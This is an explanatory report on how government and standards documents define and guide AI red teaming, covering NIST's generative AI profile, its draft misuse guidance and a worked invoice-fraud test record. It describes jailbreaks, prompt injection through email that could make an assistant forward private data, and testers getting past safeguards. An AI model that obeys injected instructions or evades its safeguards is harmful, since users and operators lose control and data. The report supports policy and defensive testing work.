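# Government and standards guidance on AI red teaming

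## What official documents mean by AI red teaming

AI red teaming is a structured attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that its makers can fix the weakness or judge the risk. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team played the enemy. Cybersecurity professionals adopted it for teams that imitate real attackers to test an organisation's defences, and AI developers borrowed it from them. Since 2023, governments, standards bodies, an industry forum and security groups have published guidance on how to do AI red teaming, but they define it differently.

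An exercise often starts from a threat profile, which describes who might misuse a model, through what chain of tasks, and with what harm. The organisers then decide how much access testers get. This can range from the public interface to the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Testers spend much of their effort trying to get past safeguards, which are measures against harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or other material the model reads, to make it act against its user or operator. Where the real task would be too dangerous to attempt, testers substitute a harmless proxy task. They often report results as an attack success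 rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal. Developers publish some results in a system card (or model card), a document released with a new model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

Red teaming is related to benchmarking, penetration testing and auditing, but differs from each. A benchmark gives every model the same questions and scores the answers, whereas a red team also looks for failures that no existing question tests for. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in through weaknesses in computers, networks and software, and it doesn't have to test whether prompts can make a model behave in unintended ways. An audit checks a system or an organisation against requirements set beforehand, and it doesn't have to involve any attacks.

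### Four definitions

The longest official definition of AI red teaming is in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort" that looks for flaws and weaknesses in an AI system, "often" under controlled conditions and together with the system's developers. The testing is "most often" done by dedicated red teams, which use adversarial methods to look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse. The definition requires only that the effort be structured and aim to find flaws, because "often" or "most often" qualifies the other features.

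That wording spread quickly, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes it in full. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the best-known government definition no longer has legal force. In a later order, he described his predecessor's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025).

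The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published an *Issue Brief* on the meaning of red teaming in October of that year. The *Issue Brief* defines it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". The important addition is "capabilities", because a model that explains virology well may help somebody make a weapon even though it has no flaw in the ordinary sense.

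The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US critical infrastructure, defined AI red teaming differently in November 2024. *AI Red Teaming*, by CISA officials Spring and Bawa, calls it "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems", meaning evaluation by testers from outside the company that built the model. It classes red teaming under TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), the US government's umbrella term for checking that a system works as it should. This classification is part of a broader argument for treating AI testing as software testing. The definition doesn't mention attackers, so an outside evaluation without an adversary would seem to qualify.

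The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), from the Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, defines red teaming as an evaluation method used "to check the effectiveness of response structure and countermeasures for AI Safety". (This is the English version; the Institute refers readers to the original for accuracy.) The method assesses effectiveness "in terms of how attackers attack AI systems", where attackers are people who intend to abuse or destroy the system. The guide uses "AI safety" broadly, to include fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security, but it gives testers a narrower task than the American texts do, which is to check whether the defences work.

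### Three test cases

The differences look small on paper. They matter more when the definitions meet things that companies actually do.

| Definition | Own staff jailbreak the company's model | A program sends thousands of attack prompts | An expert explores a model with no set goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Yes | Yes | Only inside an organised exercise |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company organises it |
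| Spring and Bawa, for CISA | No | Only if an outsider runs it | Only if the expert is an outsider |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Yes | Yes, if it imitates a real attacker | Doubtful |

The documents disagree most plainly about whether in-house work counts as red teaming. One of the Forum's own examples is Microsoft's testing of Bing Chat, its first product to use OpenAI's GPT-4 model. More than 50 specialists from across the company attacked the product in weekly sprints as it matured. The Japanese institute likewise expects firms to run exercises either internally or with a third party. Under Spring and Bawa's wording, Microsoft's sprints would not count as red teaming because its own staff ran them. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI write that independent testers strengthen trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". They also defend internal teams, which can start earlier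 and can work where intellectual property or legal problems keep outsiders away.

None of the four definitions depends on whether a person or a program writes the prompts. Google DeepMind's example in the Frontier Model Forum case studies is fully automated. One language model wrote test questions, a chatbot version of DeepMind's Gopher model answered them, and a scoring model picked out the harmful answers. This produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies, and the generated questions did at least as well as human-written ones from earlier work. Under the CISA definition, the same program would count as red teaming only if an outside evaluator ran it. The Japan AI Safety Institute cautions that standard evaluation tools alone cannot adequately confirm that countermeasures work. Automated testing also can't sensibly be called red teaming when a developer just runs a fixed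 list of attack prompts on every new version, because that is effectively a benchmark.

An expert who tests without a set goal is the hardest case to classify, because red teaming is supposed to be "structured". Under the executive order, red teams look for unforeseen behaviour, which nobody can specify in advance, so the work must allow some exploration. But a lone specialist with no plan and no records is still hard to call a structured effort. The Forum applies the term more broadly in its examples. Before Bing Chat, more than 20 Microsoft specialists probed the raw GPT-4 model to find as many risks as they could, in a round the company describes as "open ended and exploratory". OpenAI also often gives its testers open-ended instructions when it wants to learn about new risks.

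That first Microsoft round fits the Japanese definition badly because the specialists had the model without any of Microsoft's mitigations, so there were hardly any countermeasures to check. It is unclear whether OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 fits the CISA wording. The 41 researchers and professionals were external, but OpenAI chose them and decided what they could access, and Spring and Bawa do not say how independent a third party has to be.

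A company that says it has red-teamed a model may therefore have used an in-house team, a script or a panel of outside scientists, and each of these meets at least one official definition. If a customer wrote the CISA definition into a contract, however, a developer with a large and skilled internal team could fail to meet it. No definition sets a minimum number of hours or testers, or requires the company to publish its findings. Readers learn very little from the claim unless the company also says who attacked the model, what they were looking for, which version they tested and which safeguards were on.

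### How far each kind of document binds anyone

CISA's definition, the strictest of these, comes from a blog post, which is not binding. The Forum's brief is not binding either. An executive order has more force, but Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* entry describes such orders as directives to officials in the executive branch. They affect companies only through what those officials then do, and a later president can withdraw them.

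Most documents on red teaming fall into one of six kinds, and the weakest is draft guidance. An agency publishes a draft to collect comments and may rewrite or drop it. Guidance on the misuse of models from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside the US Commerce Department, is still a draft. NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a newer draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Final guidance has a settled text but is still advice. NIST's profile on generative AI and the Japanese guide are both final, though the Japanese guide's publisher expects to revise it as the technology changes. Guidance from Singapore and Korea is also advice, as are the guides from OWASP, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, three security organisations outside government.

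ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, publish technical specifications, which are one step short of full international standards. Nobody has to follow them, but a buyer can name one in a contract so that the supplier knows exactly which text applies.

Codes of conduct and company pledges both rely on companies' promises. Governments or other bodies write a code and invite companies to adopt it, as the G7 group of large democracies did for developers of advanced AI in 2023. A company makes a pledge itself, sometimes at a government's request. Leading developers made such pledges under Biden, and in September 2026 Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" in a new voluntary pact. As of 8 November, his administration had not said how it would monitor the pact, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

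A government can punish a developer for skipping the tests only if a law requires them. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires adversarial testing of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. The United States has relied on voluntary measures. When its testing centre took on a new role in 2025, its tasks included helping industry to develop "voluntary standards" and making "voluntary agreements" with developers, according to SSTI, a US organisation that follows technology policy.

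### The US centre's three names, and "super intelligence"

That centre sits within NIST and tests frontier models, the most capable ones available. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It appears in documents from October 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is small for its task. ABC News put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and it had no permanent director in November 2026.

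The center's stated role has changed less than its name. In June 2025, NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on "commercial AI systems". The agency's page on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* has the same description, but with "commercial SI systems" instead.

An executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that SI in the order means whatever US law already defines as AI. Biden used the same definition in 2023: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations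 or decisions towards goals that people set. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the current wording in law.

The order does not apply to existing regulations, contracts or grants, so both vocabularies will stay in use for years. NIST's main page now has the heading *Super intelligence* directly above a link to the AI Risk Management Framework, which keeps its original name. Outside government, "super intelligence" usually means something stronger. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, a post for the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond reserves the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that outdo human experts in several respects, and explicitly excludes spam filters and chess engines. NIST's use of the term in its titles does not imply that level of ability. In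 its November draft, "SI-driven uplift" means what a person can do with an AI model beyond what they could do without it.

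## NIST's generative AI profile and its public red-teaming exercise

NIST published its generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), in July 2024. It lists actions, including red teaming, that organisations can take to address the risks of systems that generate text, images, audio or video.

### Twelve risks and 212 actions

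The profile builds on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide that divides AI risk management into four functions: setting policies and responsibilities (Govern), working out how people will use a system and what could go wrong (Map), testing the system (Measure), and deciding what to do about the results (Manage). A profile applies these functions to one technology or setting.

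NIST lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One is easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Three more concern harmful output: dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or abusive content; and "confabulation", NIST's word for confident falsehoods. The others are data privacy, intellectual property, information security, information integrity (mostly disinformation), harmful bias, environmental impact, unhealthy reliance on AI, and untraceable components from suppliers. NIST included only risks that had evidence behind them in 2024 and left out speculative risks from future systems.

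NIST suggests 212 actions for managing these risks. Each has an ID and tags for the risks it addresses. MS-2.7-007, for instance, is the seventh action under item 2.7 of the Measure function. Eleven actions mention red teaming by name, seven of them under Measure.

| Action | What NIST suggests |
|---|---|
| GV-3.2-002 | Consider adjusting roles over the life of a large or complex system, including roles in testing and red teaming |
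| GV-4.1-002 | Write policies for measuring risk in context, using standard protocols and exercises such as red teaming or independent outside evaluation |
| MP-5.1-005 | Use adversarial role-play, red teaming or chaos testing (breaking parts of a system on purpose) to find unforeseen failures |
| MS-1.1-006 | Monitor whether outputs are equitable across groups, and seek feedback from affected communities through red teaming or other structured means |
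| MS-1.1-008 | Decide for which uses, capabilities and harms exercises such as red teaming would help most |
| MS-1.3-002 | Run evaluations, red teaming, impact assessments or similar exercises, consulting people who know the setting or represent those in it |
| MS-2.7-007 | Red-team the system's resistance to attacks on itself and to use in attacks on others |
| MS-2.8-002 | Document the instructions that red-teamers and data annotators receive |
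| MS-2.10-001 | Red-team for leaks of training data and of personal, confidential or copyrighted information |
| MS-2.11-002 | Measure bias, partly by red teaming with prompts that change one detail or give very little context |
| MG-1.3-002 | Monitor whether risk controls work, for example through red teaming, field tests or user feedback |

Only MS-2.7-007 and MS-2.10-001 call for red teaming outright. The other actions that mention it either list it as one method among several or cover related paperwork and planning. NIST attaches the CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) tag to three of these other actions but to neither of the first two, which is surprising given how much later government testing has concentrated on weapons. In 2024, NIST interpreted the research as showing that language models gave would-be attackers little help beyond what a search engine provides.

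The count of eleven slightly understates how much red teaming the profile covers, because NIST also describes adversarial work without using that term. In MS-2.6-007, which does have the CBRN tag, NIST asks organisations to check regularly whether people can get round a system's safety measures. In MS-4.2-001, it asks for adversarial testing "at a regular cadence".

### Who should be on the team

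Most of the profile's practical advice is in an appendix on testing before release. In it, NIST classes red teaming as "structured public feedback", alongside focus groups and field tests. Its short definition of red teaming follows Biden's executive order but adds "inaccurate" outputs to the flaws a team might look for and drops the mention of adversarial methods. A red team could therefore test whether a chatbot invents train timetables, even if nobody intends any harm.

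NIST distinguishes four types of red team. The first is made up of ordinary users, who bring their own experience and may be given instructions and materials. These teams work better in large groups. The second consists of specialists in a field such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity. The third combines the two when an organisation can't recruit enough specialists, with experts checking or rewriting prompts written by members of the public. This may also cover more kinds of attack. In the fourth, a generative AI system attacks alongside people, which can cost less than using people alone. NIST thinks humans and AI may be good at drawing out different harms, but doesn't say which harms suit each.

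The quality of the results depends on who the testers are. NIST recommends a mix of disciplines and demographic groups, with knowledge of the field and culture in which people will use the system. Under a separate action, MS-1.3-003, organisations should verify that testers are not directly involved in developing the same model. Colleagues from another department would meet this condition but not CISA's requirement for a third party.

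According to the appendix, red-teaming results need "additional analysis" before an organisation acts on them. NIST doesn't describe the analysis, but its reasons are fairly clear from the surrounding pages. Jailbreaking tests may not assess reliability systematically, and behaviour in a laboratory may not carry over to real use. A single successful jailbreak shows that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it or whether a real attacker would gain anything.

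### From a risk to a record

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that reads customers' email. One information security risk is that a prompt injection in an incoming email could make the assistant forward private data. MS-2.7-007 lists prompt injection among the attacks to red-team, along with data poisoning (tampering with training data), model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and several other techniques. It also covers misuse of the system to write malicious code or phishing messages.

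Before the test, the company would model the threat (GV-3.2-005), decide where red teaming would be most useful (MS-1.1-008) and write down the testers' instructions (MS-2.8-002). Afterwards it would share the results with whoever has authority to approve the release (MS-2.3-003) and document how they affected the design and the "go" or "no-go" decision (MS-4.2-005). If it released the assistant with remaining risk it considered tolerable, it would record the trade-off (MG-1.3-001). It would keep the history of the testing under a retention policy (GV-1.5-003).

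Someone reviewing that file a year later could see what the company told its testers and what it decided, but might not learn how many attacks the testers tried or how many worked. The heading above MS-2.7-007 calls for documented evaluation, but NIST sets no format for red-team findings. It does suggest minimum fields for reports of incidents after release in GV-4.3-002, such as the date, the system, a description and who was affected.

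### How much is enough

The profile's main weakness as red-teaming guidance is that NIST sets no minimum for hours, testers, attempts or access. A company could give three employees an afternoon with its email assistant and accurately say that it had carried out MS-2.7-007.

NIST had heard about problems with industry red teaming before it published its generative AI profile. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer of its AI Safety Institute, spoke at a February 2024 workshop that led to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Hoda Heidari, a Carnegie Mellon professor, described her group's review of six industry exercises. The exercises often had goals as broad as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, which can push testers towards whatever is easiest to explore. The teams, the time and access they had, and what companies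 published all varied a lot.

Heidari proposed questions that every exercise should answer. Beforehand, the organisers should state the system's version and safeguards, the threat model, who is on the team and why, and what would count as success. During the exercise, they should specify the testers' time, computing power, instructions, methods and access, and ask whether these resources match a real adversary's. Afterwards, they should determine who can read and verify the report, whether the exercise met its own criteria, and whether a "blue team" will follow up with fixes. The profile covers the testers' instructions and partly covers the questions about the team and what happens to the results. It has little on time, access or criteria for success.

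The counterargument is that a voluntary document for every sector can't set such numbers. A frontier developer and a hospital buying a chatbot face different risks, and NIST writes that implementation will vary with the risk, the system, its lifecycle stage and the organisation. Some actions may not apply to a given reader. NIST does ask organisations to set their own minimum thresholds for approving a release (GV-1.3-002), and to match the type and robustness of independent evaluations to the risks they have identified (GV-3.2-001).

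This is a good objection to requiring a fixed number of hours, but it hardly applies to Heidari's list, because nearly everything on it is a question that a hospital can answer as easily as a frontier developer can. NIST could have asked organisations to record how long they tested and with what access, and let them decide the amounts, just as it suggested fields for incident reports.

### The order to write guidelines, and what became of it

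Biden's executive order had asked for something closer to what Heidari wanted. A footnote in NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) quotes the order's instruction to establish guidelines, "including appropriate procedures and processes", that would enable developers to conduct red-teaming tests. The instruction applied especially to dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that could also be used for harm, and exempted AI in national security systems. NIST wrote the generative AI profile in response to a separate instruction in the same order.

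In May 2024, NIST wrote on its website that it "will develop guidelines for AI evaluation and red-teaming". A version of the page from after that July's releases has "is developing" instead, and lists what NIST had produced by then: the draft on misuse, a free program called Dioptra for measuring how certain attacks degrade an AI system, and ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a testing programme launched on 28 May. None of these is a finished procedure for red teaming. Trump revoked the order, and with it the instruction, before NIST had finished the misuse guidance.

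The profile remained in place after the order ended, and NIST does not appear to have revised or replaced it by early December 2026. However, NIST is revising the framework on which the profile is based. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. In a presentation on 27 March, NIST (2026) listed a revised framework among its upcoming work, and in August it still described the revision as in progress. NIST has also begun to reissue related documents with new terminology. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks, which uses "SI" in place of "AI" and has a new document number.

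The Action Plan's instruction mentions the framework but not the profile. But a profile has to fit its parent document, and two of the profile's twelve risks are disinformation and environmental impact. Extending the cuts to bias would also affect red teaming, because six of the eleven red-teaming actions are tagged as addressing bias. For one of these, MS-1.1-006 on equitable outputs, bias is the only tag.

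### The public exercise

NIST also helped test the profile in a public red-teaming exercise. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the exercise's design in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. Several of them worked for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran the exercise, and another, Reva Schwartz, was one of the NIST staff who produced the profile.

The first stage took place online in September and October 2024 as part of the ARIA pilot. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter, and 457 people enrolled. It was a capture-the-flag contest, in which participants compete to complete set attacks, with three language models and three scenarios. Participants tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical itineraries from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. These tasks have lower stakes than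 ones involving weapons or hacking, but they let people without security training take part, and NIST includes inaccurate outputs among the flaws worth finding.

For the second stage, the organisers picked testers from the 30 highest scorers and brought them to CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security, in Arlington, Virginia, on 24–26 October. Four model owners had applied to have their systems attacked. The targets were office software built on generative AI. A participant's blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, mentions ordinary chat, a system that answers from retrieved documents, and a video avatar generator. Two teams of testers looked for failures in six risk categories.

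According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards in two days. This suggests that a skilled group with no inside knowledge can quickly find many weaknesses that developers have missed. But the figure comes without the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate an attack success rate, or a breakdown by severity, which would show whether any of the 139 were dangerous.

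The testers also had to judge how useful AI 600-1 was as a framework for their testing. Kennedy and colleagues started from the criticism that popular lists of harms are "too general to be readily operationalizable", because what counts as harmful depends on local norms and on where people use the system. They describe this assessment as one of the event's two objectives, but their paper doesn't report what the testers concluded about any of the six categories.

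The testers wrote a report on the vulnerabilities they found and the exploits they used. A participant wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that it "was never published", noted that this was January 2025, and invited readers to "draw your own conclusions". The Decoder also says the reasons were reportedly political. The administration changed that month, which fits this explanation, but a change of government can also stall a report without anyone deciding to suppress it. Kennedy and colleagues still credited the Arlington event to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner" when they presented their paper at a workshop of the same conference in 2025.

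## How NIST's draft misuse guidance says to red-team safeguards

NIST's draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, comes closer than the generative AI profile to the red-teaming procedure that Biden's order requested. It addresses testers' time and access and what counts as success, which the profile mostly leaves out. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second, still the latest, in January 2025. The guidance is voluntary and mainly meant for companies that develop large general-purpose models. It covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents or bias.

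### Where red teaming fits

NIST organises the work under seven objectives. Before training a model, the developer works out who might misuse it and how (Objective 1) and decides which safeguards are needed (Objective 2). If a stolen copy would be dangerous, the developer protects the model from theft (Objective 3). The developer then measures what the model can do and whether the safeguards hold (Objective 4), and uses the results to decide whether and how to release the model (Objective 5). After release, the developer looks for actual misuse (Objective 6), which may add to the threats identified at the start. Objective 7, disclosure, can apply at any stage.

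The main instructions on red teaming are in Practice 4.2, "Red-team safeguards". Practice 4.1 covers tests of what the model can do, such as whether it can write a convincing scam message, while Practice 4.2 covers whether a malicious user could get that help despite the safeguards. The results inform later decisions. A developer should have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it (Practice 5.1), and should consider another red-team exercise if it adds safeguards afterwards (Practice 5.2). Red teaming can also show whether the systems that detect misuse after release work (Practice 6.1).

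### From a threat profile to a goal

Under Practice 1.2, the developer lists threat profiles before training begins. Each profile covers the attackers, their chain of tasks, how the model could help with each task, and the harm. One capability may need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a government would use it differently.

A hypothetical company plans to release a writing assistant and worries about invoice fraud. Its profile describes a group of five people with ordinary computer skills who want money. They have to choose a small business, pose as one of its suppliers, persuade it to pay a false invoice and move the money. The model could help them write messages and answer the victim's questions, but would be little use for moving the money. The harm is the loss to the business.

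The company next estimates the risk (Practice 1.3), counting only what the model adds to tools that criminals already have. NIST gives an example calculation in an appendix on cyberattacks. If a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an operation's time, each attack takes 80% as long, so attackers can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If these attackers cost businesses $40 million a year, the added risk is $10 million a year. NIST warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be this simple, because each extra target may be harder to fool, or cheaper attacks may draw in more criminals.

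NIST doesn't explain how to turn a profile into a red-team goal. The natural choice is a task in the chain that the model could help with and the safeguards should prevent. Here, the goal is to get the assistant to produce a usable set of messages from a fake supplier. Testers can't defraud a real business, so they use a proxy task in which the business and the supplier are fictitious and no message leaves the test system.

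### The nine recommendations

NIST makes nine recommendations under Practice 4.2. It rarely gives reasons for them, but most are easy to reconstruct.

An adequately resourced team should pursue a goal set in advance, or a related proxy task, under realistic conditions (recommendation 1). Setting a goal avoids the vagueness that Heidari's group found in industry exercises. The proxy should be at least as easy as the real harm, counting both the difficulty of the task itself and any that safeguards add. If skilled testers fail at an easier task, they probably couldn't cause the real harm either, but their failure at a harder one would show very little. In the fraud example, the proxy is easier than the crime because testers don't have to research a real business or fool anybody. Success at the proxy is therefore limited evidence, since a message that looks usable might still not get money out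 of a real bookkeeper.

Developers should choose people who can succeed at the task (2). Relevant factors include expertise, independence from the developer, diversity of perspectives and freedom from conflicting incentives. For example, an engineer whose bonus depends on the release date has an incentive to overlook problems. The fraud company therefore hires six outsiders: two former fraud investigators, three security testers and a sociologist who studies scams.

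The team also needs a clear task, a measure of success, and incentives and accountability for completing it (3). Otherwise, testers who gave up early could report the same failure as testers who tried thoroughly. The company counts an attempt as successful if two outside fraud examiners both rate the messages usable, and it pays the team a bonus for each success.

The developer should compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of the attacker in the threat profile (4). Where the team falls short, the developer can compensate by making the job easier, for instance by giving testers more access to the model or splitting a complex task into parts.

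Testers should have at least as much information about the model as an attacker would, and the developer should state what the testers don't know about the design of the safeguards (5). If a team fails to get past the safeguards because it lacks facts that a criminal could easily find, the safeguards look stronger than they are. Legal risk can have the same effect. Asking a chatbot to help with fraud would normally break its terms of service, which might deter an honest tester but not a criminal. The developer should try to remove legal and institutional obstacles, and consider waiving its terms of service and the testers' liability (6).

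Attackers may have anything from limited access through an API (a programming interface that lets other software use the model) to the model's code and weights. The developer should consider each level of access and find the lowest one at which the red team succeeds (7). This helps it decide how to release the model, since a model that is hard to misuse through a chat window may be easy to misuse once anyone can download it. NIST also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product (8). If testers fail only when the safeguards are on, the safeguards are probably preventing the misuse. If they also fail without safeguards, the model may be incapable of the task, and a more capable successor with the same safeguards could be dangerous.

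The last recommendation concerns what becomes public after the test (9). The developer should consider whether it will learn of a weakness before everyone else does, and how quickly it could fix the problem. A good test result may mean little three months later if somebody has since posted a working jailbreak. The danger is greater with downloadable models, because developers have very limited ways to withdraw or restrict copies already in circulation.

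### The finished record

For each exercise, NIST suggests documenting the risks it addresses, the goal given to the team, the team's composition and expertise, and the resources, level of access and time available to it. NIST also suggests including a high-level summary of the results that covers how far the team succeeded at its task, the team's interpretation of the outcome, and any other relevant characteristics of the exercise.

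The fraud company's record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Invoice fraud against small businesses by a five-person criminal group |
| Goal | Obtain a usable set of messages from a false supplier to a fictitious business |
| Team | Two former fraud investigators, three security testers and a sociologist, all from outside the company |
| Resources and time | 240 paid hours: 160 for attacks and 80 for preparation and reporting |
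| Access | The model without safeguards, the API with safeguards, and the finished assistant; an outline of the safeguards but not their full design |
| Success | Without safeguards, 18 of 20 attempts; through the API, 3 of 150; in the assistant, 0 of 150 |
| Team's interpretation | The model can do the task, the API's safeguards sometimes fail, and the assistant needs longer testing |
| Other characteristics | Each attempt lasted half an hour; two outside examiners judged the results |

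The attack success rate is 90% without safeguards, 2% through the API and zero in the assistant. The safeguards help, and the API is the lowest level of access at which the team succeeded. The company would have good reason to hold back the API, fix the weakness and repeat the exercise.

This record is more precise than NIST's wording requires. Neither item mentions the number of attempts, so a company could satisfy both by writing that its team had "limited success". NIST also sets no minimum for hours or team size. But even a thin record would tell readers how much time and access the testers had, so they could judge how strongly a failure to break the safeguards suggests that the safeguards work.

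### What no success means

The assistant resisted all 150 attempts, which took 75 hours, but the company still has to decide whether to release it. If the five fraudsters in the threat profile each spent 20 hours a week on the assistant for six months, their time would total about 2,600 hours, enough for 5,200 attempts of the same length.

NIST has no formula for this gap, but simple probability shows why it matters. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, the team would have an 86% chance of seeing no successes in 150 attempts. The fraudsters, with 5,200 attempts, would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once and could expect about five successes. Even if the chance per attempt were 2%, the team would see no successes in 150 attempts about one time in 20.

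This calculation treats attempts as independent and equally likely to work, which they wouldn't be in practice. Criminals learn from failure and share what works, so their odds might improve. But the company might notice repeated attempts and close their accounts. The result supports a claim that six skilled people failed in 75 hours, but it doesn't show that a patient group would fail too.

More testing time would narrow the gap, as would the extra help NIST recommends for under-resourced teams. The developer can also leave a "margin of safety" when it decides on release (Practice 5.3), as a buffer for the additional time, resources and knowledge attackers may have. NIST suggests a larger margin where the risk is more severe or less certain, but doesn't say how to calculate it. In the fraud example, the company might limit the assistant to a small group of customers at first and watch for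 misuse. That approach would be harder to justify if the threat were a biological weapon.

### What the developer should disclose

Objective 7 has separate recommendations for disclosure to the public and to other organisations. Practice 7.1 recommends that developers regularly publish transparency reports, for example by updating them for each major new version of a model. NIST recommends including the methods and results of evaluations before and after release, in as much detail as public safety allows. Descriptions of safeguards should likewise leave out details that would make the safeguards ineffective. The fraud company could publish its success rates and team size but withhold the three successful conversations.

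Practice 7.2 covers sharing information with other developers, companies that build on the model and others in the supply chain. NIST recommends sharing at least as much detail as its documentation items contain, along with threat profiles so that companies can pool knowledge. Classified or highly sensitive material is an exception, and some of it may be suitable only for national security authorities. Under Practice 7.3, developers report verified cases of misuse to third parties such as incident databases.

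These recommendations would give outsiders access to most of a red-team record. But each has a condition about safety or appropriateness, and NIST lets the developer decide whether the condition applies.

### What changed between the drafts

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits feedback from more than 70 experts for improvements to the second draft. The main additions were three appendices, one on measuring misuse risk, one on cyber misuse, and one on chemical and biological misuse. NIST also put more emphasis on the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools, and adapted the advice for developers of open models. The announcement doesn't mention changes to Practice 4.2, but the two drafts differ there in several ways.

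| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | To justify saying that misuse is unlikely, verify that an adequately resourced team can't achieve it | Evaluate whether an adequately resourced team can achieve it |
| Independence | Rely on outside experts who are meaningfully independent | Consider independence among other factors |
| Gap between team and attacker | Account for it explicitly when interpreting the result | Resource the team as well as possible and consider extra help |
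| Lifespan of results | Define the period for which they apply | Consider when weaknesses will become public and how fast a fix is possible |
| Safeguards on and off | No recommendation | Consider testing both ways, and in a finished product |
| Record of results | Results at varying levels of access, and a summary of the team's strategies | Level of success and the team's interpretation |

NIST's second draft improves on the first by adding tests with and without safeguards and a record of what the testers themselves think, but most of its other changes weaken the practice. Under the first draft, a developer could call misuse unlikely only if a capable team had attempted an attack and failed. The second draft drops that condition. It still tells developers to account for the gap in resources when they interpret capability tests, but no longer tells them to do so for red-team results. There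 is a security argument for not circulating testers' strategies, though a developer could have kept that part of the record private.

### What respondents wanted

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, published comments by Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) on the first draft. They were concerned that developers couldn't tell whether the guidance applied to them. They estimated that at least 180 public models met the more measurable parts of the guidance's definition of the models it covers, such as size and training method, but the definition also requires a model to perform well at tasks that pose "a serious risk". They proposed that developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations should follow the most extensive practices and that other developers should follow lighter versions.

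Schuett and colleagues also recommended that developers of the most capable models prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers would then have to explain why a red-team result justifies release, not just report that the exercise took place. NIST didn't add this practice, but it dropped its recommendation to set a risk threshold for each threat profile and now recommends matching safeguards to capabilities. That is closer to what Schuett and colleagues wanted, since they considered risk estimates too unreliable to decide releases.

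The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, called the second draft "a marked improvement" but objected to its weaker guidance on independence. It accepted that developers sometimes need internal experts, for example to protect sensitive information. But it wanted NIST to discourage relying on them exclusively and to recommend independent experts for red teams, because employees have a strong interest in the outcome. The group also asked NIST to state the purpose of each suggested document, since a record for outsiders needs a different form from an internal one. The red-team items would benefit from this, because a "high-level summary" may suit the public, but engineers who have to repair a safeguard need much more detail.

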